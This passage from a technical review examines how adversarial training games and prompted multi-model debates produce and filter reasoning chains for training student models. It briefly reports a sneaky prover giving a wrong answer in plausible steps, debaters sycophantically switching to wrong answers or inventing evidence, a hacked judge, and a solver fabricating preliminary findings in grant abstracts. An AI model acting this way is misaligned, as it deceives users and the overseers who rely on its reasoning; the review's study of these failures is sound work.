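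The comparison probably overstates the benefit of splitting the two jobs. In the ordinary game the prover had to write its proof straight away, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax. Their models, prompts and training algorithms also differed from OpenAI's. The translator could easily preserve the solver's accuracy, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator's answers matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that its steps supported those answers.

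One example illustrates the problem. People borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. The solver and the untrained translator both wrote out this addition. After eight rounds of training, the translator listed the 42 books and the 126 books, then gave the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps and answered 126. A verifier could tell which text was correct only by doing the missing addition itself. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

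Even so, the experiment suggests a useful way to make reasoning chains, since correctness and clarity can come from two models. A developer could train a solver by RLVR, keep its correct solutions, and have a translator rewrite them for the student. If the rewritten chains were too terse, the developer could retrain the translator without changing the solver. The developer would have to remove wrong solutions before translation, because the translator must support the solver's answer whether it is right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, Kim and Lee's reward still favours a version that the verifier rates slightly more convincing than average over one it rates less convincing.

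A student trained only on the translations might have the same difficulty as the prover that scored 22.3%, because it would learn to write a finished proof without the rough work that produced the answer. Training it instead on the solver's chain followed by the translation would preserve both but make each record longer.

### Scoring the chain slice by slice

A verifier's score for a whole solution doesn't show which part was bad. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the reasoning chain into slices. Its method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the discriminator is a language model that reads reasoning.

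A program splits each chain at natural breaks and merges the pieces into slices of about 320 tokens. The discriminator answers yes or no on whether each slice is sound. If n slices get verdicts s₁ … sₙ, each 0 or 1, the solver's reward is

R = m + (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

where m is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A correct solution with 18 sound slices out of 20 earns 1.9, while a wrong one with 20 sound slices earns 1. Two wrong attempts can also earn different rewards, so the solver can learn something from a problem it never gets right.

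The discriminator trains alongside the solver and receives two rewards, one for distinguishing the solver's slices from slices of reference chains and one for giving verdicts that match whether the final answer was correct. The second reward is noisy because a chain with a wrong answer can contain many sound slices.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 61.3% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 43.7% to 53.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion, compared with the same models before any further training. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary RL on final answers brought the Qwen model to 56.3%, so the discriminator accounts for 5.0 points of its 7.3-point gain. Using a fixed discriminator, prepared in advance to judge slices, brought accuracy to 58.6%, and training the discriminator alongside the solver added another 2.7 points. They give no such breakdown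 for the Llama model, so its 10-point gain may include a sizeable share from ordinary RL.

Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from strengthening a critic, while Kenton and colleagues suspected that a fixed critic was useless. In this experiment, a fixed opponent helped and a trained one helped more. But this solver had an answer key throughout, which limits how far a discriminator could mislead it.

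DeepSeek-AI had already distilled both starting models from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains, so neither was a base model. The adversarial training therefore came after SFT on chains, whereas it comes first when a student learns from an adversarially trained solver. The reference slices apparently came from DeepSeek-R1 too, since the training dataset supplies DeepSeek-R1's chains. If so, part of the reward was for resembling the model's original teacher.

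Discriminators can transfer style effectively. In a separate demonstration, Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, then used it to train a solver that never saw Gemini's chains. Before this training, human experts could tell the solver's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time. Afterwards, they could do so 55.9% of the time, close to chance. The test did not measure whether the reasoning had improved.

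The discriminator's verdicts on slices are of mixed quality. In one printed example, the solver claimed that every multiple of 4 is the difference between two positive squares, and the discriminator correctly rejected the slice, since 4 is a counterexample. In another, the discriminator approved a slice that gave 15 as the minimum of an expression, and called the reasoning rigorous. Its explanation gives the expression as √(x² + 144) + √((15 − x)² + 81), which can't be less than 12 + 9 = 21, so the approved answer is impossible if that is the expression in the problem.

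Slice length affects how much the solver can learn from the verdicts. AIME accuracy was 57.4% with 160-token slices and 56.5% with 1,120-token slices, about the same as without a discriminator. Short slices often contain no explicit error and very long ones usually contain at least one, so in both cases the discriminator gives nearly every slice the same verdict. The solver's reward also averages the verdicts, so the training update doesn't target the slice that was wrong.

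### Learning from reference answers

Liu and colleagues also tried training without the answer key. They stopped each attempt after three slices and used only the discriminator's verdicts. The solver scored 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of ordinary RL. The discriminator still had reference chains to learn from.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific, 2026) goes further and uses only reference answers. The solver writes reasoning and then an answer. The discriminator, called a judge in the paper, reads the problem and one answer, but never the reasoning. The solver's reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer came from the reference set. Meanwhile, the discriminator trains on a mix of reference answers and the solver's latest ones.

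At first, a discriminator can tell reference answers from the solver's by superficial differences such as length or formatting. Once the solver has matched those, only deeper differences remain. In multiplication, the answer is a number, so almost the only difference is that the reference answers are always right.

Bou and colleagues tested this on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. All three tasks have known answers, which the researchers did not use in the solver's reward. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except that a readable but failed attempt in Countdown-Code gets 0.2.

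| Task | Discriminator's reward only | RLVR | SFT on reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The leads over RLVR on the first two tasks are within the margin of error. The lead on molecular formulas is clear, possibly because RLVR provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt is wrong, while the discriminator can still rank the attempts. The solver also trained for longer with the discriminator than with RLVR, and it needed a large discriminator to do this well. In Countdown-Code, the solver had 1.7 billion parameters and the discriminator had 32 billion. When both had 1.7 billion, the score was only 0.718.

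The models in the SFT column were trained on bare answers and answered without reasoning first, so their results don't test fine-tuning on reasoning chains. They failed almost completely at multiplication but did well on molecular formulas, which suggests that some tasks need written reasoning much more than others. An informative fourth column would show a student fine-tuned on the adversarially trained solver's reasoning.

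The method is meant for tasks with no answer key. Bou and colleagues trained a solver to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Biomedical experts tried to pick the generated abstract from a pair that included a real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and at most 37% for abstracts written by three frontier models. A panel of five language models chose wrongly less often, about 35% of the time.

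Later in training, the abstracts included hypotheses based on preliminary findings. The solver was given only the project's title, so it must have made the findings up. Real grant abstracts do cite preliminary findings, so rewarding a solver for writing abstracts that resemble real ones encourages it to invent some.

A fixed judge did worse in a related experiment on biomedical paper abstracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared each generated abstract with a real one and guessed which was real. The solver's reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Training a discriminator alongside the solver avoided this collapse.

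*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward. The discriminator compares the solver's outputs with human demonstrations, but its score counts only if a verifier passes the answer. The discriminator also trains only on solver outputs that pass, so it can't rely on wrong answers to tell the solver's writing from a person's.

### What the chains might be good for

None of these experiments trained a student model on the solver's chains, so the chains' value for that purpose has to be inferred from the rewards. A reward for correct answers alone should produce chains that show how to solve hard problems, but it does not discourage repetition or unreadable passages. Those chains are probably best used to train a student whose accuracy matters more than its explanations, and as input for a translator to rewrite.

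Solutions from a prover-verifier game should suit small students better, because a small model had to be able to check them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines transfer utility as whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning to reach the correct answer. A developer could measure this on a sample of chains as a preliminary test that takes little compute, before running SFT. But following a chain in a prompt is easier than writing one, and the test doesn't measure whether a student's own chains would stay legible after fine-tuning.

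The slice-by-slice method suits SFT particularly well because the discriminator's verdicts should reduce the number of false steps that come before a correct answer, which the student would also learn to write. The obvious control would be a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's own chains, since the discriminator partly rewards resemblance to its reference chains. If that student did equally well, a developer could skip the adversarial training.

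When only reference answers are available, the discriminator never sees the chain, so training puts no direct pressure on the chain to be sound or readable. These chains should be most useful for tasks where people have good examples but no way to score an answer. For grant abstracts, the developer would also have to remove chains in which the solver plans what findings to invent, or the student would learn to invent findings too.

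## Generating chains from prompted debates

Most studies that train a student take their chains from prompted debates, largely for practical reasons. Running existing models is much easier than training two players against each other, which requires a reward that keeps them balanced and can take days and still fail, as it did for Guan and Hou. The debaters can be any models that read and write text, including commercial ones whose weights outside developers can't update, and a debate can mix models from different companies. Srivastava and colleagues describe one such method, ReConcile, in which models from several families choose an answer by confidence-weighted vote.

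### The usual protocol

Most prompted debates follow the pattern of Du and colleagues, in which debaters first answer independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own in rounds. The rounds usually continue until all the answers agree or the debate reaches a fixed limit. If the answers still differ at the limit, the most common one is chosen.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested three versions of this exchange: each debater reads all the other responses, each debater reads only a few of them, or a central agent merges the responses. The debate can also end with an explicit vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) prompts each debater to copy out its solution without explanations or remarks about agreement, and then to vote for one of the solutions by number. Copying out only the solution removes the reasoning, so a developer collecting chains would have to save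 the text from before this step.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, also tested an adversarial version. One agent proposes a solution, another responds with a counter-solution, and after some rebuttals a judge reads the transcript and decides. This looks like the games used to train solvers, but the verdict doesn't change either agent's or the judge's weights.

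### Debate, Train, Evolve

Debate, Train, Evolve, by Srivastava and colleagues, starts from the usual protocol but gives the debaters stricter instructions, called reflect-critique-refine. Each debater must first look for errors in its own reasoning, then criticise exactly two other solutions, then revise. To stop debaters from copying each other, any debater that changes its answer must add at least one reasoning step that nobody has written before. The mathematics prompt in the appendix is looser. Debaters must identify errors in all the solutions and defend, correct or switch their answers with an explanation, but the prompt doesn't specify a number of critiques or require a new step.

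After the debate, Srivastava and colleagues use a program to extract a single rationale. It keeps the steps that appear in at least two debaters' responses, along with any step that introduces a new symbolic manipulation. Agreement between debaters is some evidence that a step is right, but a step can be new and wrong. In the treasure-chest debate, the first copy's faulty calculation, 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds, was new when it appeared, so the rule, taken literally, would keep it.

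The student then trains by reinforcement learning, so the method avoids RL only for the debaters. For each problem the student writes eight responses, and each one earns

reward = 2v + 0.5f + 0.5e^(−n/120)

where v is 1 if the response gives the debaters' agreed answer and 0 otherwise, f measures whether it follows the required format, and n is its length in tokens. A well-formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the agreed answer and 0.68 if it doesn't. If the debaters had settled on 560 gems in the treasure chest, a student that correctly answered 595 would get the lower reward.

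The extracted rationale doesn't appear in this formula or in the student's prompt, since the student writes its responses from the problem alone. If the researchers had replaced every rationale with random words and kept the agreed answers, the formula would have given the same rewards. The appendix lists a slightly different reward, which replaces the length term with points for a numeric answer and for the right number of formatting tags, but it doesn't use the rationale either.

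To update the student, training compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Because of the division, small differences in reward can produce large differences in advantage. Suppose all eight responses match the agreed answer, but four have 100 tokens and four have 140. The rewards are 2.72 and 2.66, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the responses had given the wrong answer. So on easy problems, the published formula mostly trains the student to write shorter responses.

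The trained student replaces its earlier version among the debaters, and debating and training repeat until validation accuracy stops improving.

### What the student gained

Srivastava and colleagues trained six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school word problems altered to be harder than the originals, one round of training raised accuracy by an average of 8.92 points. The smallest model gained the most, going from 42.00% to 55.92%. The trained models, each answering alone, also beat the three-agent debates by an average of 2.38 points.

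The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, the original grade-school problems, fell from 90.67% to 88.32%. Srivastava and colleagues examined its first-round traces and attributed the drop to shortcuts that hurt it on easier questions. But if the published reward is accurate, the model never received the text of the traces, so it must have learned any shortcuts in some other way, possibly from the bonus for short responses.

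The appendix reports second-round results for four models on both datasets, and no model beat its published first-round score. The smallest model's best second-round result on GSM-Plus was 50.12%, nearly six points below its first-round score.

The appendix also makes the headline gain look less reliable. It lists six training settings for each model, with different numbers of steps and sampling temperatures, and most of the published scores match the best of the six. The average gain on GSM-Plus over all six settings is about 4.9 points. This average includes some short runs that may not have trained long enough to help, but it also includes long runs that did badly, one of which lowered the smallest model's score to 19.00%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored below its starting point on GSM8K in all six settings.

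The starting scores have another problem. Two copies of a model that always choose the most likely next token write the same solution, so they have nothing to debate. Srivastava and colleagues ran such pairs for four Qwen models on GSM-Plus, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Yet the pairs scored 4.5 to 5.6 points higher than the same models alone. Debate can't explain that difference, which may come from the prompt or from the way a program read the answers. The four Qwen students gained an average of 8.7 points over the starting scores, but only 3.6 over these pairs. The second comparison is fairer if the students and the pairs were tested under the same conditions.

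### What this says about the chains

The researchers ran seven ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. The most relevant one replaced RL with SFT on what they call debate answers. Accuracy on GSM-Plus rose from 42.00% to 47.31% for the smallest model but fell from 61.75% to 58.33% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 68.62% to 67.89% for the 7-billion-parameter one. This variant is closer to fine-tuning on chains than the main method is, and its results are poor. But they are weak evidence, because the description doesn't make clear whether the SFT targets included the rationales.

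Another ablation kept only the problems on which the debaters had gone through at least one round of criticism. The students did 4.43 points worse on average than when they trained on all the problems, including those on which the debaters all agreed immediately. This makes sense if the students learn only from the agreed answers, because problems with immediate agreement add more answers, and probably more reliable ones. It doesn't show that uncriticised chains are better for training, since the students trained on fewer problems and the reward ignored the chains.

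None of the seven ablations changed the rationales while keeping the agreed answers, or trained a student on answers from a simple vote. The result is therefore evidence that a model can improve without an answer key by learning to match answers that several models agreed on. It doesn't show whether the criticism was useful or whether the debate's text would make good training material. Testing the text as training material would require SFT on it, or on a recorded graph of the discussion, and comparing the results with SFT on chains from other sources.

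Many chains from a prompted debate also haven't faced any criticism. When three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model debated GSM8K problems, the average debate lasted 0.22 rounds. At least 78% of the problems therefore ended with immediate agreement. A chain from one of these problems is an ordinary chain that happened to agree with two others. A developer who wants criticised chains needs harder problems or weaker debaters.

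### How prompted debates go wrong

Harder problems and weaker debaters also produce more bad revisions. Debaters often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that another debater states confidently, which Srivastava and colleagues call sycophancy. They define the sycophancy rate as the fraction of debaters that switch to another's incorrect answer without adding new reasoning. With the original prompt from Du and colleagues, the rate was 0.28 for three copies of the smallest model they trained. When two answers conflicted, debaters also preferred the one with the longer explanation, even when its logic was weak. Reflect-critique-refine cut the mean sycophancy rate on GSM-Plus from 0.28 to 0.13.

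Even with the better prompt, revisions went in both directions. For debates between three copies of one model on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the appendix counts how often debaters changed their answers:

| Debaters | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 414 | 393 | −0.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 265 | 317 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 193 | 652 | +9.7 |
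| Qwen, 7 billion | 33 | 110 | +2.4 |

The change in accuracy is relative to the single model. With the smallest debaters, the exchange introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected. Checking against an answer key would catch these mistakes, but a pipeline that treats the consensus as correct, as Debate, Train, Evolve does, would train the student on some of them.

Mixing models helps only if they are about equally good, because two weak debaters can outvote a stronger one or persuade it to abandon a correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-mini, which have similar accuracy on GSM8K, reached 88.63% together in their best setting, 1.75 points above the better of the two. But when two copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model debated with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the team got 55.12%, compared with 62.77% for the larger model alone.

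A prompted opponent can be even worse. Li and colleagues ran several kinds of exchange in which Pangu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Pangu family, played every role, including the judge. On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematical word problems, the model scored 61.71% alone with its extended reasoning turned off. Ordinary debate made little difference, at 62.09%, but the adversarial version lowered accuracy to 48.37%. In that version, the second agent had to oppose the first whether or not the first was right. Unlike a trained critic, it also had no chance to learn which objections work.

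On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the adversarial debates also used the most tokens on average of the four methods tested, and some debate-style exchanges ran to about 70,000 tokens. Failures were concentrated among the problems that used the most tokens, so the long exchanges were rarely worth the compute. Prompted debate takes little compute compared with training two players, but not necessarily compared with other ways of sampling chains.

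Reflection did better and used much less compute. In this method, a reasoner writes a solution, and a reviser criticises it once and writes a new one. It scored 67.78% on GSM-Hard and also beat ordinary debate on ARC-Challenge, 91.81% to 90.27%. A developer who wants chains with a mistake, a criticism and a correction can get all three from one short exchange. But reflection lowered Pangu's accuracy on programming problems by 4.27 points when the model's extended reasoning was turned on, so the benefit may not carry over to models that already check their own work.

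### Debate or voting

Several debaters write several solutions, and taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy even if the debaters never communicate. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by having five copies of a model answer independently, taking a vote, and comparing it with votes after two, three and five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with the best of nine debate settings for each model:

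| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote on the debaters' first answers. The gap between debate and voting was largest on arithmetic, where Qwen's initial vote was right 99% of the time and its vote after five rounds of full exchange only 67%. On at least 32% of these problems, the debaters started with a correct majority and lost it during the debate. Du and colleagues had found the opposite on arithmetic with an older model, so the result depends on the model and the set-up. In Choi and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen did better with debate than with voting on some tasks. On professional medicine questions, the best debate led by about two points, whether the debaters were identical or had different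 roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a theorem. They represent a debater's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose a debater has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a count for each. If every debater is right 60% of the time, this adds 3 right counts and 2 wrong ones on average, and the expected belief after the round is

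(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

The belief in a particular debate may rise or fall, but its expected value never changes, which makes it a martingale. Voting, by contrast, can improve accuracy when the debaters answer independently. If five independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. After the debaters have read each other's answers, their mistakes tend to coincide, so a later vote corrects fewer of them.

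The theorem assumes that debaters respond only to how many debaters gave each answer, and not to their arguments, which are the part of debate that is supposed to help. Choi and colleagues found that their debaters' mean accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen debaters in the appendix of Srivastava and colleagues changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which implies that their mean accuracy rose. The theorem also doesn't explain why debate ended up much less accurate than a single answer on arithmetic.

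If debate neither helps nor hurts on average, favouring correct answers during the exchange should improve the results. Choi and colleagues had debaters keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen and two rounds of full exchange, this raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the simple vote. They also tested an oracle version, which can't be used on new questions because it requires knowing the answer. In this version, a debater that reaches the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate, and accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds.

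However, people generating training chains often know the answers, so they can keep every chain that reaches the right one, whatever the group decided. It then matters less that debate often loses to voting, and more how many good chains debate yields compared with independent sampling for the same number of tokens. Choi and colleagues' result is a bigger problem when the consensus serves as the answer key. It suggests that Debate, Train, Evolve might have obtained labels at least as accurate by taking a vote among independent answers instead of using debate.

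### When debate adds something

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) argues that the usual forms of debate fail because of the goals they give debaters. In competitive debate, debaters trying to win over the judge invented evidence and made overconfident claims. In consensus-seeking debate, they repeated each other's arguments almost word for word and dropped disagreements that could have revealed the truth. Both kinds of transcript would be bad material for a student, because the first contains false statements and the second contains the same chain several times.

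In their alternative, collaborative debate, debaters are told to supply evidence that the other side missed, concede its correct points and state how confident they are. A program checks that their quotations match the source. The main task was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses, scored by F2, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. With two debaters of similar ability, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, collaborative debate scored 86.3, consensus-seeking debate 85.0 and a vote 81.5. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. The vote still scored below collaborative debate when given more samples, up to 28 model calls.

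When paired with Mistral-Small, a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0 in consensus-seeking debate and 79.2 in collaborative debate, both worse than working alone. Chen and colleagues also found no benefit on GSM8K, where a single Qwen model given several attempts matched or slightly outperformed collaborative debate at every budget. With the largest budget, collaborative debate solved six of 30 competition problems and the single model solved four, too small a difference to be conclusive.

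They support the method with a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as the alternatives, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. The proof defines collaborative debaters as wanting to provide information about the truth, but prompting a model to do this doesn't guarantee that it will. The proof also compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcomes of the other two.

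The experiments are more convincing than the proof, and they agree with the results on voting. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they gain little from reading each other's solutions that they couldn't have written themselves. Models from different companies make different mistakes, and Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfect combination of two models' verdicts would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Debates between different models of similar strength, on problems where they often disagree, are therefore the most promising source of chains that independent sampling from one model wouldn't produce.

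## Choosing which chains to keep

A batch of chains from a game or a debate will include wrong answers, near-copies of the same solution, and problems the student can already solve. Six kinds of filter can thin it out:

| Filter | What it needs | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answer | An answer key | Right answers reached by guessing or by wrong steps |
| Judge's verdict | A model that can assess solutions | Wrong solutions that look convincing |
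| Survival of a critique | A critic, and usually a judge | Errors that the critic misses or the judge overlooks |
| Agreement among solvers | Several chains per problem | Mistakes that most solvers share |
| Diversity | A measure of similarity between chains | Unusual chains that are wrong |
| Difficulty for the student | The student's own attempts and an answer key | Problems that look hard because the key is wrong |

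An answer key is the most reliable of these where one exists, but it only checks the final answer. A chain that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes will pass. Lucky guesses will also pass, and they are more common on questions with few possible answers. Suppose a solver correctly works out 400 of 1,000 yes/no questions and guesses the other 600. It will get about 700 right, but in about 300 of those chains (43%), the reasoning didn't produce the answer.

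Checking against an answer key also rejects some good chains. In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked whether it would be unusual to find a yellow perch, a freshwater fish, in the Red Sea. The model began with "No" but then concluded, correctly, that it would be unusual. The scoring program read the "No" and marked the response wrong. Some keys are also wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that they abandoned several benchmarks because of poor labels. Criticism can help find such mistakes. Their debates on one programming benchmark exposed mismatches between the problems and the tests meant to check the solutions.

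Filtering by agreement among solvers doesn't require an answer key, but it works worst on hard problems. If each of three solvers has a 30% chance of being right, and all the wrong attempts make the same mistake, the majority is right only 22% of the time. When the majority is wrong, the filter keeps the chains with the common mistake and discards any correct chain, which might have taught the student the most.

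When an answer key is available, a critic is more useful for checking steps than for checking answers. A developer can first discard the chains with wrong answers, then use a critic to look for a faulty step in each remaining chain. The judge would then have to rule on that step rather than the final answer.

### Purity and yield

Without a key, the composition of the training set depends on how often the judge accepts correct and wrong chains. Suppose a solver writes 1,000 chains, of which 700 are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct chains and 40% of the wrong ones keeps 630 + 120 = 750, and 84% of those are correct. The table compares this judge with three others:

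| Filter | Correct chains accepted | Wrong chains accepted | Chains kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 40% | 750 | 84% |
| Judge with a critic | 80% | 15% | 605 | 93% |
| Hacked judge | 90% | 85% | 885 | 71% |
| Judge with an overharsh critic | 30% | 10% | 240 | 87.5% |

The share of correct chains depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

correct kept / wrong kept = (700 / 300) × (correct accepted / wrong accepted)

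The ratio of acceptance rates is 2.25 for the judge alone, 5.33 with the critic added, and only 1.06 for the hacked judge, so the hacked judge's filtered set is hardly better than the original 1,000 chains. This failure is easy to miss because the hacked judge accepts as many correct chains as before and keeps more chains in total.

The overharsh critic produces a purer set than the judge alone, but it throws away 490 of the 700 correct chains. Many of these probably solve hard problems, because a weak judge can check an objection to an easy solution but may have to rely on the critic for a difficult one. Suppose 100 of the correct chains solve hard problems, and the judge accepts 34% of the correct chains on easy problems and 6% on hard ones. It still keeps 210 correct chains, but only six of them solve hard problems.

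Hard problems also lower purity, even if the acceptance rates don't change. If only 20% of the chains on hard problems are correct, 57% of the chains that the judge with a critic keeps are correct, compared with 36% for the judge alone. A developer should therefore measure both acceptance rates separately for easy and hard problems, using a sample with known answers.

### When a critic improves the labels

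*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures how these rates change. In each test, a strong model wrote a solution, the same model critiqued it, and a weaker model from the same family judged the result. The critic could agree with the solution. On competitive programming problems, a single critique by Qwen3.5-122B made the judge 35.0 points less likely to accept a wrong solution and 1.8 points more likely to accept a correct one. For the Gemini pair on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, acceptance of wrong solutions fell by 20.5 points and acceptance of correct ones rose by 12.3 points.

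By contrast, the judge in the Claude Opus pair had been rejecting too many correct solutions to the same puzzles. The critique raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. For the two pairs that did not benefit, no change was larger than 4.5 points.

Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems. The table shows their results in macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge would score 1.

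| Task | Critic and judge | Solution only | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
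| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

One independent critique gives most of the benefit of a full debate. In the original three pairings where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A developer filtering chains can therefore ask for one critique of each and skip the rest of the debate.

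In four of the eight rows, a judge given one critique did clearly better than a judge given only the solution. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare debate with consultancy. On mathematics, the consultant's arguments for its own solution lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, so the critic mostly reversed that drop. The solution-only comparison is the better guide for filtering, because the solver doesn't need to argue for its chain.

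A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that give balanced verdicts, and that debate judges agree with the solver less often than consultancy judges do. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also beat consultancy in plain accuracy, by about 11 points for both pairs on the puzzles and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on programming. Those gains are therefore not just an effect of the metric.

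The judges may not have done much checking. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably just deferring to the critic. If so, a developer could drop the judge and filter chains by whether the critic agrees with the solution.

This shortcut depends on a cooperative critic. The same commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agree that it isn't adversarial. By the end of training, the critic in the DeepMind game rarely conceded, so its disagreement was almost useless for telling whether a solution was correct, and a judge with such a critic has to check the solution itself.

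Using the stronger model as the judge may be simpler still. On programming, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801 when it judged solutions without a critique, while the weaker judge scored 0.846 with a critique from Qwen3.5-122B. Replacing the judge therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that adding the critique did. Removing the weaker judge's instructions to be sceptical also helped, raising its score on solutions alone to 0.746.

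All these scores measure the accuracy of the labels, and a student may not benefit from every improvement in accuracy.

### Whether a purer set teaches more

The OpenThoughts project, which builds public datasets for training reasoning models, tested many filters by fine-tuning student models on the filtered data. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports more than 1,000 experiments, none of which used chains from a debate. In each, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a base model), usually on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

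One study compared filters for mathematics answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers, and for each filter a student model was trained on 31,600 of those that passed. A student trained on a random half averaged 41.6, and one trained on all 63,200 averaged 41.9. Keeping answers verified by a GPT model gave 40.0, and removing answers with long paragraphs gave 38.0. The long-paragraph filter also cut the student's programming score from 14.9 to 5.7. DeepSeek-AI had discarded long paragraphs too, to make its chains readable.

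*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* found the same pattern in programming and science, where no answer filter did clearly better than keeping everything. The comparison slightly favours keeping everything, because the student trained on the unfiltered set saw twice as many examples. A strong teacher may also have left the filters few wrong answers to remove, whereas a solver that gets 70% of its answers right would leave them more.

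Filtering the questions worked better than filtering the answers. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each question, and keeping the hardest ones raised the average score by about 6% over a random selection. For mathematics, keeping the questions to which a language model gave the longest responses raised the average score by about 4%. These measures of difficulty aren't specific to the student model, so a question that is hard for GPT-4o-mini may be easy for the student or far beyond its ability.

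Diversity of questions helped less than the researchers expected. Students trained on the two best sources of programming questions averaged 41.3, compared with 36.4 for those trained on sixteen sources. Sampling sixteen answers to each question worked about as well as using more questions with one answer each, so someone with few hard problems can have the solver attempt each one many times.

The choice of teacher also mattered, and the strongest model did not produce the best students. Students of QwQ-32B scored higher than students of DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points when the questions were about programming and 2.6 points when they were about mathematics. But DeepSeek-R1 itself scores 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on a graduate-level science test and 23 points higher on an engineering entrance exam. A solver's win rate or accuracy after adversarial training is therefore an unreliable guide to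 how well a model fine-tuned on its chains will perform.

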